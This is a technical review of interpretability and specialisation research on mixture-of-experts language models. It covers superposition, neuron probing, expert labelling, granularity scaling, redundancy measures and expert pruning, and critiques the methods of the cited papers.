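Superposition is useful because most concepts are rare. If a dense layer reserves one neuron for chess openings, the model computes that neuron for every token, even though almost no tokens involve chess. Sharing the neuron among several rare concepts wastes less computation and causes little interference.

A chess neuron in an expert that runs mainly on text about games is rarely computed on other text, so the model gains less by sharing it between concepts than it would in a dense layer. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, describe this as replacing compression with selection. Routing also limits interference, because a concept shares neurons only with other concepts in the same expert.

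This argument depends on the router sorting tokens by content. A random 2% of tokens would contain nearly as many concepts as the full text, so an expert that received them would have nearly as much to store as one that received every token.

The ratio of concepts to neurons matters too. A dense layer with 1,000 neurons and 5,000 concepts has five concepts per neuron. If it is sliced into 10 experts of 100 neurons each and the concepts are divided perfectly, each expert has 500 concepts, which is still five per neuron. With 10 full-size experts, each has 1,000 neurons for its 500 concepts, enough for every concept to have its own neuron. The argument therefore supports sparser routing more clearly than finer granularity. But a dense layer with 10,000 neurons would have just as much room, so a fair test has to check whether routing helps beyond the extra parameters.

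### Measuring overlap in toy models

Chaudhari also led the *MoE Lens* study of a trained DeepSeekMoE, but the 2025 work uses artificial models small enough to measure superposition exactly. Each input is a list of numbers, one for each concept. Most of the numbers are zero, and the rest are random values between 0 and 1. The model must compress the list into fewer hidden dimensions and then rebuild it. Elhage and colleagues introduced this task in 2022 for dense networks. Chaudhari and colleagues replace the single compressor with several small ones, the experts, and add a router.

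Let Wᵢ be the vector that represents concept i in an expert. Its length is about 1 if the expert fully represents the concept and 0 if the expert ignores it. The concept's share of the hidden dimensions is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all concepts, including i. A concept that overlaps with no other has a D of 1. For three arrows at 120 degrees in a plane, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25, so each concept gets two-thirds of a dimension. A simpler measure is the number of represented concepts per dimension, which is 1.5 for the three arrows. Any value above 1 means superposition.

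A dense model with 20 hidden dimensions and 100 concepts represented more concepts per dimension than expert models with the same total number of parameters. Among the expert models, concepts per dimension fell as the number of experts rose from 4 to 10 to 20. The expert models had less overlap between concepts but rebuilt their inputs less accurately than the dense model, though this gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

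The paper's main conclusion is that sparser models have less superposition, but this experiment is evidence about granularity. The models activate 1 of 4 experts (25%), 2 of 10 (20%) and 5 of 20 (25%), so sparsity barely changes, while the size of each expert falls from 5 dimensions to 2 to 1.

The measure may also account for some of the fall. For a model with several experts, Chaudhari and colleagues take a weighted sum of the experts' concepts per dimension, then divide by k, the number of experts used per token. They describe each expert's weight both as the probability that the expert is used and as its average routing weight. Usage probabilities add up to k, so dividing by k gives a proper average. Routing weights add up to 1, so dividing by k would make the figure for the 20-expert model, where k is 5, a fifth of what it should be.

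Other experiments in the paper do lower the active fraction, by keeping one expert active while raising the number of experts from one to two or three. Experts in the larger models mostly represented the concept under study with less overlap than the dense model did. But each added expert also increased the total number of parameters, so the extra capacity alone could explain the improvement.

Chaudhari and colleagues also counted how many concepts each expert stored without superposition. They trained 100 models on data with 100 concepts. Each model had 10 experts, with one active at a time, and each expert had 10 hidden dimensions. They then repeated the experiment with routers initialised to send particular concepts to each expert.

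| Concepts stored without superposition | Experts, standard initialisation | Experts, concepts assigned at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 9 |

With standard initialisation, nearly half of the 1,000 experts had no such concept. All the experts together had 706, or about 0.7 each, although each had room for 10. Even in this simplified setting, sparse routing left most of the hidden space in superposition. Assigning concepts at the start raised the total only to 1,014.

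Experts were more likely to receive inputs containing a concept they stored cleanly, as one would want from specialists. Experts with one cleanly stored concept processed 9.6% of inputs on average, but 18% of those that contained the concept and 67% of those that contained only that concept. This pattern favoured important concepts, and in smaller models where every concept counted equally towards the loss, experts put all of them in superposition.

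Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" in an unusual way, for concepts whose directions barely overlap, whether or not those directions line up with neurons. For example, two concepts can have perpendicular directions that both run diagonally across the same two neurons. The concepts don't interfere with each other, but each neuron responds to both. Less superposition therefore doesn't necessarily make single neurons interpretable.

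### More experts in image classifiers

Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, removed experts from trained vision models and recorded which image classes lost accuracy. Their layer gives every expert a weight, often exactly zero, instead of selecting the top k. It builds all the experts' weight matrices from shared factors, which makes large expert counts practical. In a small language model with 256 experts per block, these layers need 57 million parameters, compared with 14.5 billion for ordinary experts.

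They fine-tuned two existing image models, CLIP and DINO, to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They then set one expert's weights to zero and measured the fraction of its accuracy that each class lost, d. An ideal single-class expert would cost one class all its accuracy and leave every other class unharmed. An expert's "class-level polysemanticity" is its distance from that ideal:

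p = √[(1 − d_max)² + Σ d_c²]

Here d_max is the loss in the worst-hit class, and the sum runs over all the other classes. An expert that is the sole support for one class has a p of 0, and one that is the sole support for 31 classes has a p of √30, about 5.5. The average p fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024.

Part of this trend arises because more experts are sharing a fixed number of classes. If 32 experts divide 1,000 classes, each must support about 31, whereas 1,024 experts could take one class each. The measure also mixes focus with importance. Removing an expert that hardly matters changes almost nothing, which gives a p of about 1, so a fall in p from 3 to 1 could mean that experts have become redundant. Oldfield and colleagues excluded experts whose removal had no effect, but not those whose removal had very little. Their class-by-class charts are better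 evidence, because they show that the damage from removing an expert is concentrated in fewer classes as the expert count rises. Example images fit this pattern, with one expert in a 32-expert model handling alligators, limousines and a quilt, while many experts in a 256-expert model kept to one class or one broader category.

Oldfield and colleagues also used groups of experts to correct a classifier of celebrity photographs that recognised blond hair in only 41% of blond men. They identified the combination of experts typically used for images of blond men and adjusted the classifier's output for that combination, without retraining. Accuracy for blond men rose to 85%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. A standard threshold adjustment did about as well for blond men but reduced overall accuracy to 92.4%. Because the edit used a weighted combination of experts, it did not require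 any single expert to be devoted to blond men.

This is good evidence that more experts can mean narrower experts when the task has a fixed list of classes. It provides little evidence about sparser top-k routing, which these models do not use. For language, Oldfield and colleagues offer only qualitative evidence. They show the tokens on which experts in a small language model have the most weight, such as compound adjectives for one expert and equality signs for another. They acknowledge that some experts are not monosemantic.

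### Finding concepts in single neurons

The most ambitious test on real language models comes from Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They used k-sparse probing, which measures how few neurons are enough to recognise a concept. The k in the name is the number of neurons, from 1 to 64, and has nothing to do with the number of active experts. The procedure has five steps:

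1. Choose a concept, such as "this token is in the denominator of a fraction" in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which are examples of it.
2. Record the activations of every neuron in one component, either a dense feed-forward layer or a single expert. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sends to it.
3. Rank the neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples and non-examples, and keep the top few.
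4. Train a linear classifier on those neurons with three-quarters of the tokens, and score it on the rest.
5. Repeat this for every layer, and for every expert in each layer, and keep the best result in the whole model.

The score is F1, which combines the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of true examples it finds. If one neuron does almost as well as 64, the concept is concentrated in that neuron. If the score climbs with more neurons, the concept is spread out, as superposition would predict.

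Herbst and colleagues probed six dense models and six expert models for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 20 features of computer code, 12 features of LaTeX, and 10 simple properties such as starting with a capital letter. The concepts did not include subjects like biology or law.

Expert models often came close to their best score with one neuron, while dense models needed more neurons. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that has about as many total parameters but seven times as many active ones. Among the expert models, Mixtral, which activates 25% of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing explains the difference better than total size does, and that neurons become more monosemantic as routing becomes sparser.

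### The search favours models with more experts

The fifth step is a problem because it picks the best result from a larger pool when a model has more experts. OLMo-7B has 32 layers, so its result is the best of 32. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, so its result is the best of 1,024. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers, so its result is the best of 6,144.

Each expert's classifier is also tested on fewer tokens than a dense layer's, which has 1,250 test tokens. If the router spread a concept's tokens evenly, an expert in Qwen3 would have 78. Scores from small samples vary more by chance, so the best of several thousand will usually be too high. Choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove this bias. Herbst and colleagues describe a training set and a test set, but no third set for choosing the best expert.

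To see how much this could matter, suppose that every classifier in every model has a true accuracy of 85%, so no model is better than any other, and that the classifiers' errors are independent. The last column shows the typical best score in a search of each size.

| Model | Active fraction | Components searched | Test tokens for each | Best score by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 1,250 | 0.87 |
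| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 | 313 | 0.90 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 156 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.3% | 6,144 | 78 | 0.97 |

In the calculation, chance alone ranks Qwen3 above Mixtral and OLMoE above OLMo-7B, as in the real results. The size of the effect also matters, because Herbst and colleagues plot the scores for different active fractions on a scale that runs only from 0.90 to 1.00. The calculation does not estimate the actual bias, because real classifiers differ in quality, routers do not spread tokens evenly, and F1 is not the same as accuracy. But the bias is in the same direction as the reported trend, because across all six expert models, those with lower active fractions also have larger pools, from 256 components in Mixtral to 3,055 and 6,144 in the two sparsest.

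More test tokens would reduce the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but some advantage would remain. Experts differ, so the best of 1,024 is likely to be better than the best of 32 even with perfect measurement. Herbst and colleagues fairly describe their method as comparing upper bounds, since a high score shows that one neuron in the model tracks the concept well, not that a typical neuron does.

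The router's filter in the second step causes a different problem. The original tokens are half examples and half non-examples, so a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.67. If a router sends an expert mostly numerators, and 95% of the tokens left after filtering are examples, the same classifier has an F1 of 0.97, even if the expert's neurons contain no information about numerators. Herbst and colleagues mention no rebalancing after the filter, and a search over thousands of experts is likely to find some whose remaining tokens are very unbalanced. In such cases, the neuron's high score is due to the router's selection of tokens.

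Because the router is part of the model, a concept that the router and a neuron isolate together can reasonably count as isolated. But this is a claim about expert layers, which is different from claiming that their neurons are less polysemantic. As a control, researchers could give a dense layer the same advantages by dividing its neurons into 64 groups, sorting the tokens into overlapping sets by the similarity of their hidden states, and searching for the best group and set. If the dense model then matched OLMoE, the original gap would have come from the filtering and the search.

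Even a perfect classifier would not show that a neuron is monosemantic, because the method starts from a concept and looks for a neuron. A neuron that responds to both LaTeX denominators and French verbs would easily pass the denominator test, since LaTeX samples contain few French verbs. Showing that the neuron is monosemantic requires starting from the neuron and checking everything that activates it.

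The models also differ in more than their active fractions. OLMoE and OLMo-7B are similar in total size, but OLMoE has about 1,050,000 expert neurons to OLMo-7B's 350,000 feed-forward neurons, so it has three times as many neurons available to represent concepts. They also had different training data. Mixtral's experts have 14,336 neurons each and Qwen3's have 768, so comparing these two models changes granularity as well as active fraction.

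The probes still support the modest claim that, for many grammatical and formatting concepts, some expert has a neuron that picks out the concept among the tokens that expert receives. It is still unclear whether neurons in general become more single-purpose as routing becomes sparser.

### Labels for whole experts

After studying neurons, Herbst and colleagues asked whether a short description could capture each whole expert. They ran the models on 2 million tokens of varied text, in sequences of 32 tokens. To find where an expert mattered most, they multiplied the length of its output vector by its router weight. This is better than using the router alone, since an expert can be active and still add almost nothing.

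For each expert, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read 20 of the 40 sequences with the highest peaks, along with the tokens that the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. The same model then received the label with 10 other high-scoring sequences from that expert and 10 from other experts in the same layer, and judged which sequences fitted the label.

They did this for all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8. Qwen3, the sparsest of the three, had the highest average, and many of its experts' labels scored above 0.9. A judge that always answered "yes" would again get 0.67, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks, but a score of 0.9 on 20 examples allows only a couple of mistakes.

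Some of the low scores reflect poor labels rather than experts with mixed purposes. One OLMoE expert activated before ordinary action verbs such as "pull", "call" and "raise", but the labelling model described it as predicting verbs of achievement because its examples included "defeat" and "prevail". The judge then rejected most of the true cases, and F1 fell to 0.18. Another expert activated on many kinds of explanation, but its label restricted it to philosophy, law and logic because the examples included Socrates and Murphy's Law. Labels that are too narrow would also make experts seem more specialised than they are, although the judge caught these.

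A larger concern is that both the labels and the test use only the sequences where an expert's outputs are largest. The average OLMoE expert processes one token in eight, or about 250,000 of the 2 million, and twenty sequences can't represent all of those. An expert with one role that produces large outputs and a dozen that produce small ones would get a clear label and a high score. Herbst and colleagues also didn't label groups of neurons from a dense model in the same way, so the scores don't show that experts are easier to describe than parts of a dense layer.

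Herbst and colleagues also checked the labels on new text. For 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts, Gemini used the label alone to write 20 short prompts that should activate the expert, each with a target word that the expert should promote. For an expert labelled as predicting the rules of role-playing games, one prompt was about a blue elixir that restores 50 points, and the target was "mana". They then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score.

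On most prompts, the labelled expert was among the top eight. OLMoE activates exactly eight experts per token, so this means little more than that the router chose it. But a random expert would be active only 12.5% of the time, so the labels do predict routing on sentences that the labelling model had never seen. The control prompts add less evidence, because experts were inactive on 80% of the prompts written for other experts, but a random expert would be inactive on 87.5% of tokens.

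This check also falls short of a causal test, because Herbst and colleagues calculated what each expert's output adds to the target's score without switching the expert off. The calculation leaves out everything later layers do with that output, which matters a great deal for an expert in layer 4 of 16.

### Tasks, tokens or topics?

From these labels, Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow tasks, whereas other researchers hold that experts specialise in subjects or respond to particular tokens. Herbst and colleagues' best example is an expert in OLMoE's last layer. The router sends it many tokens from dense mathematical notation, including variables, commands and punctuation. Its strongest outputs come after symbols with subscripts and superscripts, and they promote closing brackets. The expert works mostly on mathematics, but its specific task is to close brackets that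 the notation has opened. Its label had an F1 of 1.0.

They also wanted a measure that did not depend on a language model's descriptions. They grouped the model's vocabulary into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 clusters of similar tokens. For each expert, they calculated how its tokens are distributed over the clusters, P, and compared this with the average over the layer's experts, Q. The specialisation score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

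S = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. A score of 0 means the expert matches the layer's average, and 1 means they share no clusters. An expert that put half its tokens into a cluster no other expert used, and otherwise matched the average, would score 0.31. Herbst and colleagues subtract the score an expert would get by chance from a limited number of tokens.

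They calculate this separately for the tokens an expert receives and the tokens it promotes. The table shows their three detailed cases from OLMoE.

| Expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

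The bracket expert receives a fairly ordinary mix of tokens but promotes an unusual mix. Scores for promoted tokens rise sharply across OLMoE's late layers and are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects.

The contrast between 5,000 clusters and 10 is weaker evidence than it seems. Merging clusters can never increase this divergence, so finer clusters tend to give higher scores whatever the experts do. The coarse clusters also may not correspond to subjects. One of the 10 consists of word stems such as "analys" and "correl", while a cluster of economic terms appears only among the 1,000. An expert in economics could therefore have a low score with 10 clusters and a high one with 1,000.

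The role-playing expert shows another limit of counting tokens, which is that the count leaves out the text around them. This expert mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", so its score for received tokens is low. Yet those words come from text about game rules, so by any ordinary definition the expert specialises in a topic, though a much smaller one than "biology" or "law". Another OLMoE expert works mostly on patents and legal documents.

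The bracket expert is a convincing case of functional specialisation, because both its inputs and its outputs indicate the same operation. The general rule that experts perform tasks rather than cover topics has less support, because Herbst and colleagues' examples include grammatical, topical and formatting experts. This mixture probably describes experts better than any single category.

Load balancing limits how single-purpose such experts can be. The average expert processes one token in eight in OLMoE, one in 16 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and one in 56 in Kimi K3. Role-playing games and LaTeX brackets each make up less than an eighth of ordinary text. Unless these experts receive far less than their share of tokens, many of the tokens they process must be of other kinds, even if their largest outputs all come from one kind. Lowering the active fraction loosens this limit, which is a sound reason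 to expect narrower experts in sparser models.

Herbst and colleagues suggest that very sparse routing may eventually produce fully monosemantic models. The expert models they tested have active fractions from 25% down to about 6%. Memory limits kept them from including DeepSeek-V3, which has an active fraction of 3.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are now below 2%. Herbst and colleagues expect their findings to hold for the largest models, but this has not yet been tested with either the probes or the labels.

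## The case that specialisation stops improving as experts are added

Splitting experts further, or adding more of them, eventually brings little benefit. In several experiments, the gains nearly stopped between 64 and 256 experts per layer. Researchers who compared experts' outputs also found considerable overlap.

Loss can stop falling without experts ceasing to become more distinct, and vice versa. A router may choose badly among many distinct experts, and two experts with similar outputs on average may still help with different tokens.

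### How the gain from smaller experts shrinks

Krajewski and colleagues put numbers on the shrinking gain. They ran more than 100 experiments on models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters, with granularity from 1 to 16. They fixed the expansion rate at 64, so the layers had between 64 and 1,024 experts. Then they fitted a formula for the loss:

L = c + (a + g/G^γ) / P^α + b / D^β

P is the total number of parameters, excluding those that handle the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The middle term is the error from the model's limited size, and the last is the error from limited training. Granularity appears only in the middle term because extra training helped about equally at every granularity.

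The fitted constants include g = 2.1, γ = 0.58, a = 18.1 and α = 0.115. Doubling G multiplies g/G^γ by 2^−0.58, or about 0.67, so each doubling yields about two-thirds as much gain as the previous one. The table shows the formula's results for a model with 25 million active parameters and about 1.1 billion in total.

| Granularity | Experts per layer | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 64 to 128 | 0.064 |
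| 2 to 4 | 128 to 256 | 0.043 |
| 4 to 8 | 256 to 512 | 0.028 |
| 8 to 16 | 512 to 1,024 | 0.019 |
| 16 to 32 | 1,024 to 2,048 | 0.013 |
| 32 to 64 | 2,048 to 4,096 | 0.009 |

Making experts finer can't improve the total gain beyond 0.192, and the first three doublings of granularity bring 70% of that. The last two rows cover granularities beyond those tested, and their gains are smaller than the formula's typical error of 0.015.

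Under the formula, making experts smaller keeps improving the model, though by less each time. The limit comes from the router, which takes more computation as G rises. When Krajewski and colleagues included this computation, the best granularity was 8 for a model with 100 million active parameters, 16 for 1 billion, 32 for 7 billion and 64 for 300 billion. At their expansion rate, that means 512 to 4,096 experts per layer. On this account, the useful number of experts rises with the training budget and has no fixed ceiling. In PEER, a research design with tiny experts, perplexity kept falling as experts were added, up to about a million.

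Krajewski and colleagues found that the formula fails in a small model with hidden states of 256 numbers, where performance got worse at a granularity of 64. With 4,096 experts, that model's router has about 1.05 million weights per layer, twice as many as the experts that process each token have combined. In a larger model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the router would have more weights than the active experts only above about 33,000 experts per layer. The decline is therefore better evidence about routing in a very small model than about how finely knowledge can be divided.

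### Experiments that level off

Muennighoff and colleagues tested granularity before choosing 64 experts for OLMoE, comparing layers that activate 1 of 8, 4 of 32 and 8 of 64 experts with the same total and active parameters. After about 130 billion tokens, increasing the number of experts from 8 to 32 had improved results by around 10% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Increasing it from 32 to 64 added only 1–2%.

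Going from 8 to 32 experts doubles the count twice, while going from 32 to 64 doubles it only once. The formula above predicts that the first step would reduce loss 3.7 times as much as the second, so a sharp drop in gains was to be expected. The benchmark gains fell even more sharply, but benchmark scores need not move in proportion to loss. The formula also put the best expert count for OLMoE's training budget at 256. Muennighoff and colleagues stayed with 64, partly because the second gain was small. They also doubted that the prediction applied, because it assumes the most efficient training length for a model's size and they planned to train OLMoE for far longer.

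A more recent test used up to 512 experts. Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, trained models of two sizes, about 118 million and 1.9 billion parameters. At each size they kept total and active parameters fixed and always activated one-sixteenth of the experts. Granularity ranged from 4 to 64 by Krajewski and colleagues' convention.

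| Experts per layer | Active | Loss, smaller model | Loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 2.995 | 2.334 |
| 64 | 4 | 2.966 | 2.320 |
| 128 | 8 | 2.960 | 2.297 |
| 256 | 16 | 2.945 | 2.304 |
| 512 | 32 | 2.951 | 2.310 |

The best setting was 256 experts in the smaller model and 128 in the larger. Using 512 was worse than the best setting by 0.21% in the smaller model and 0.58% in the larger, and in the larger model 256 was worse than 128 by 0.29%. Liew and colleagues put the variation from random seeds at about 0.4%, so only the 0.58% gap exceeds it, and only slightly. The results are convincing evidence that loss flattens after about 128 experts, but they don't establish which expert count is best, or that the best count falls as models grow. They therefore don't clearly contradict Krajewski and colleagues, who found that larger models benefit from finer experts.

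Liew and colleagues also found that adding experts can raise loss for a reason unrelated to overlap. They compared layers that activate 8 of 128 experts with layers that activate 16 of 256, this time keeping each expert's width at a quarter of the model's. Doubling the number of experts then doubles their parameters, so they made the rest of the model narrower or shallower to keep the total fixed. The 128-expert design consistently had lower loss. By their parameter formulas, the 256-expert model uses about 18% fewer active parameters per token, and Liew and colleagues attribute its higher loss to this reduction in computation. Someone who saw only the expert counts and losses could mistake this effect for redundancy among the experts.

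### When experts begin as copies

*Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) found an earlier plateau, but in upcycled models, which are expert models made by copying the feed-forward networks of an already trained dense model. To make 64 small experts, He and colleagues cut each network into eight pieces and made eight copies of each piece. They set the router's starting weights so that it always chose one copy of each piece. This makes the new model behave much like the old one at first, but training then has to make the copies differ from one another.

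Ethan He and colleagues upcycled two NVIDIA models, with 2 billion and 15 billion parameters, by copying parts of each trained model to make the experts. They compared 8, 64, 128 and 256 experts at equal computation. In the smaller model, 64 experts beat 8, but 128 and 256 added little. In the larger one, the improvement peaked at 64, and 256 experts did slightly worse than 64 or 128. The researchers suspect that the copying causes this plateau, because training may not easily find a better arrangement when the experts start as duplicates. Experts in an ordinary model start from different random weights, so the plateau may not apply to them.

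The evidence for that explanation is mixed. When He and colleagues trained with a low learning rate, which changes the weights slowly, the experts stayed very similar and the loss soon stopped improving. A higher rate made the experts more diverse and eventually gave a lower loss. However, neither shuffling the copied weights nor resetting half of them at random helped in the 2-billion-parameter model. If duplication at the start were the whole problem, breaking it up should have helped at least a little.

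Training length may also matter. These comparisons by He and colleagues used about 100 billion tokens. In runs of a trillion tokens or more, models with small experts and models with full-size ones ended at similar losses. This suggests finer experts helped the upcycled models learn faster at first but did not make them much better in the end.

### Counting distinct outputs

None of these losses shows how much the experts resemble one another. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, measured this directly in two finished models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 routed experts per layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128. They calculated each expert's average output vector over a sample of text and stacked a layer's averages as the rows of a matrix. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits such a matrix into perpendicular directions. It gives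 each direction a singular value σ, which measures how far the experts' averages extend along it. The effective rank of the layer is then

r = exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ), where pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σ σₖ²

In a given layer, r equals the number of experts if the experts' average outputs are perpendicular and equally long, and 1 if they all point the same way.

For example, a layer might have four experts whose average outputs all have length 1. Three are perpendicular to one another and the fourth is a copy of the first. The squared singular values are 2, 1 and 1, so the values of p are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The effective number of experts, r, is then 2.83, or 71% of the actual number.

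Wang and colleagues also used two other measures. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, which gives 2 in the example. The number of effective modes compares how the experts' outputs vary as well as their averages. Across all layers of both models, the highest value that any of the three measures reached was 63–65% of the expert count, and many values were presumably a good deal lower.

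This is evidence that experts overlap, but not that specialisation plateaus, because Wang and colleagues did not train the same model with different expert counts. The closest test is the comparison between their two models, which is only weak evidence against a plateau because the models differ in many other ways. A ceiling of 63–65% is about 41 effective experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and about 82 in Qwen3. If extra experts merely duplicated existing ones, the maximum in Qwen3 should have been well below twice that in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

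The effective rank can also be low when experts do not overlap. If the average outputs of all four experts are perpendicular but one is three times as long as the others, the squared singular values are 9, 1, 1 and 1, and r falls to 2.31, or 58% of the expert count. This is lower than the effective rank of the layer that contained an exact copy.

A more basic problem is that averages hide what experts do with particular tokens. For example, one expert might output a vector v for singular nouns and −v for plural ones, while another does the reverse. Over a balanced sample, both average to zero and their outputs vary by the same amount, so even the count of effective modes would not distinguish them. Yet swapping them would change every prediction that depends on either. Wang and colleagues' formula also averages over all tokens in the sample, rather than just those the router sends to each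 expert, so it includes outputs the model would never use.

### Removing the apparent surplus

Overlap in average outputs would matter more if it meant that a model could do without many of its experts. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing a quarter or half of the experts from every layer without retraining. One of their methods, PEEP, keeps the experts whose average outputs best reconstruct those of the full set, giving more weight to experts that the router uses often. The table compares PEEP with random removal in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The general average covers four benchmarks, including C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

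| Experts kept | Method | General average | C-Eval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 77.3 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| 75% | Random | 68.6 | 73.4 | 64.5 |
| 75% | PEEP | 71.4 | 68.3 | 88.9 |
| 50% | Random | 48.2 | 46.3 | 30.1 |
| 50% | PEEP | 56.7 | 44.4 | 89.7 |

Removing even a quarter of the experts noticeably lowered general performance. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, even the best method lowered the general average from 59.3 to 51.2, so a third or more of the experts can't simply be spare.

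Qwen3 did slightly better on GSM8K with half its experts removed, but the score depended heavily on which experts were removed, which weakens the result as evidence of redundancy. The model scored 89.7 with PEEP and 30.1 with random removal, whereas interchangeable experts would have given similar scores. Wang and colleagues chose which experts to keep by running the model on GSM8K training problems. The most likely explanation is that about half the experts contribute little to school mathematics, as one would expect if experts specialise. The surplus was limited even within mathematics, because the same procedure cut the score on MATH500, a set of harder problems, from 90.0 to 40.6.

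On C-Eval, by contrast, random removal did less damage than PEEP or any of the four other selection methods, at both levels of removal. For the general benchmarks, the methods had chosen experts using C4, a collection of English web text, so they may have discarded experts that matter mainly for Chinese. An expert that looks redundant on one sample of text can be hard to replace on another. This fits with Dai and colleagues' masking test, in which DeepSeekMoE performed worse when its router could not use the experts it ranked highest.

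### Redundancy and loss can part ways

In *Meta Expert*, Hua, Hong and colleagues (2026) tracked both redundancy and loss while changing how a model organises its experts. In most models each layer has its own experts, but Hua and colleagues put some or all of them in a pool shared by all layers. For example, in a two-layer model with 256 experts, the usual design gives each layer 128. If 192 are pooled instead and each layer keeps 32 of its own, each layer's router can choose from 224.

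As the shared proportion rose from none to all, loss and redundancy fell. The best designs matched ordinary models while using 70–80% as many experts. This supports the idea that redundancy is widespread, since a model that can do without a quarter of its experts with no increase in loss was presumably storing some things twice. But the duplicates may have been in different layers, where a comparison of experts within one layer would miss them.

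The result also fits poorly with the idea that a layer runs out of useful experts. Sharing experts across layers gives each router more experts to choose from without adding parameters, and lowers the fraction of them that each layer activates. In these models, experts were less redundant when routers had more of them to choose from. The comparison does not isolate the effect of expert count, because shared experts also have to work at several depths and are trained at all of them.

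In two other comparisons, redundancy and loss moved in opposite directions. When Hua and colleagues activated more of each layer's private experts and fewer shared ones, redundancy fell but loss rose. When they divided the shared pool into two groups that alternate between layers, loss fell slightly but redundancy rose, and they don't explain why. Lower redundancy therefore doesn't always mean lower loss, and a flat loss curve can't show that redundancy has stopped changing.

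Hua and colleagues suggest that private experts may be redundant because they receive too little training. If so, some of the overlap in models with many experts could come from too little data rather than too few distinct things to learn. Sparser routing sends each expert fewer tokens, so a plateau in a short training run might move or disappear in a longer one. But longer training would not remove redundancy that arises early and then persists.

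### Overlap among only five experts

Overlap can also be severe when there are very few experts. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that measured effective rank, studied reward models in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. A reward model scores possible answers to a prompt and learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. In their model, each expert is a simple linear scorer attached to a frozen language model. A router gives every expert a weight, and the final score is the weighted average of the experts' scores.

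They trained five experts on preferences from four broad areas: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. With ordinary training, the router spread its weight almost evenly, and the experts' judgements had an average correlation of 0.59. The researchers then added three terms to the training loss to concentrate the router's weight on few experts for each prompt, balance the experts' overall use, and penalise correlation between their judgements. The average correlation fell to 0.01. Among the 50 test examples on which each expert had the most weight, the average share from that expert's main area rose from 61% to 85%.

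The number of experts was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. If language models behave similarly, a study that increases the expert count under a single training objective might find a plateau that another objective would remove.

The five experts also illustrate a problem with measuring saturation by category. With only four areas, at least two experts had to share one, and a count by area would treat the extra expert as a duplicate. Both specialised in academic questions, but in the researchers' examples one handles a question about electron shells and the other a question about Eastern and Western philosophy. If the list of categories is fixed, specialisation will appear to level off once every category has an expert, even if the experts go on to divide the categories more finely.

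The same researchers used 20 experts and no fixed categories for a larger and more varied collection of preferences. A language model read the 20 prompts on which each expert had the most weight and described what they had in common. Another model judged whether 200 new prompts fitted the description. The description's fidelity is the correlation between those judgements and the weight the router gave the expert. Fidelity averaged 0.38 with the extra training terms, 0.29 without them and 0.01 in a random baseline. These correlations are modest, so the descriptions capture only part of what determines the routing.

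The extra terms made a much larger difference to skill. With them, experts were on average 15.1 percentage points more accurate than their peers on the prompts where they had the most weight, compared with 0.1 points without them. Higher fidelity did not always mean greater skill. An expert for harmful or sexually explicit requests had a fidelity of 0.62 but was only 3.4 points better than its peers, while one for competition mathematics had a fidelity of 0.42 and was 32 points better. A halt in the improvement of descriptions as experts were added would therefore not alone show that the experts' abilities had stopped diverging.

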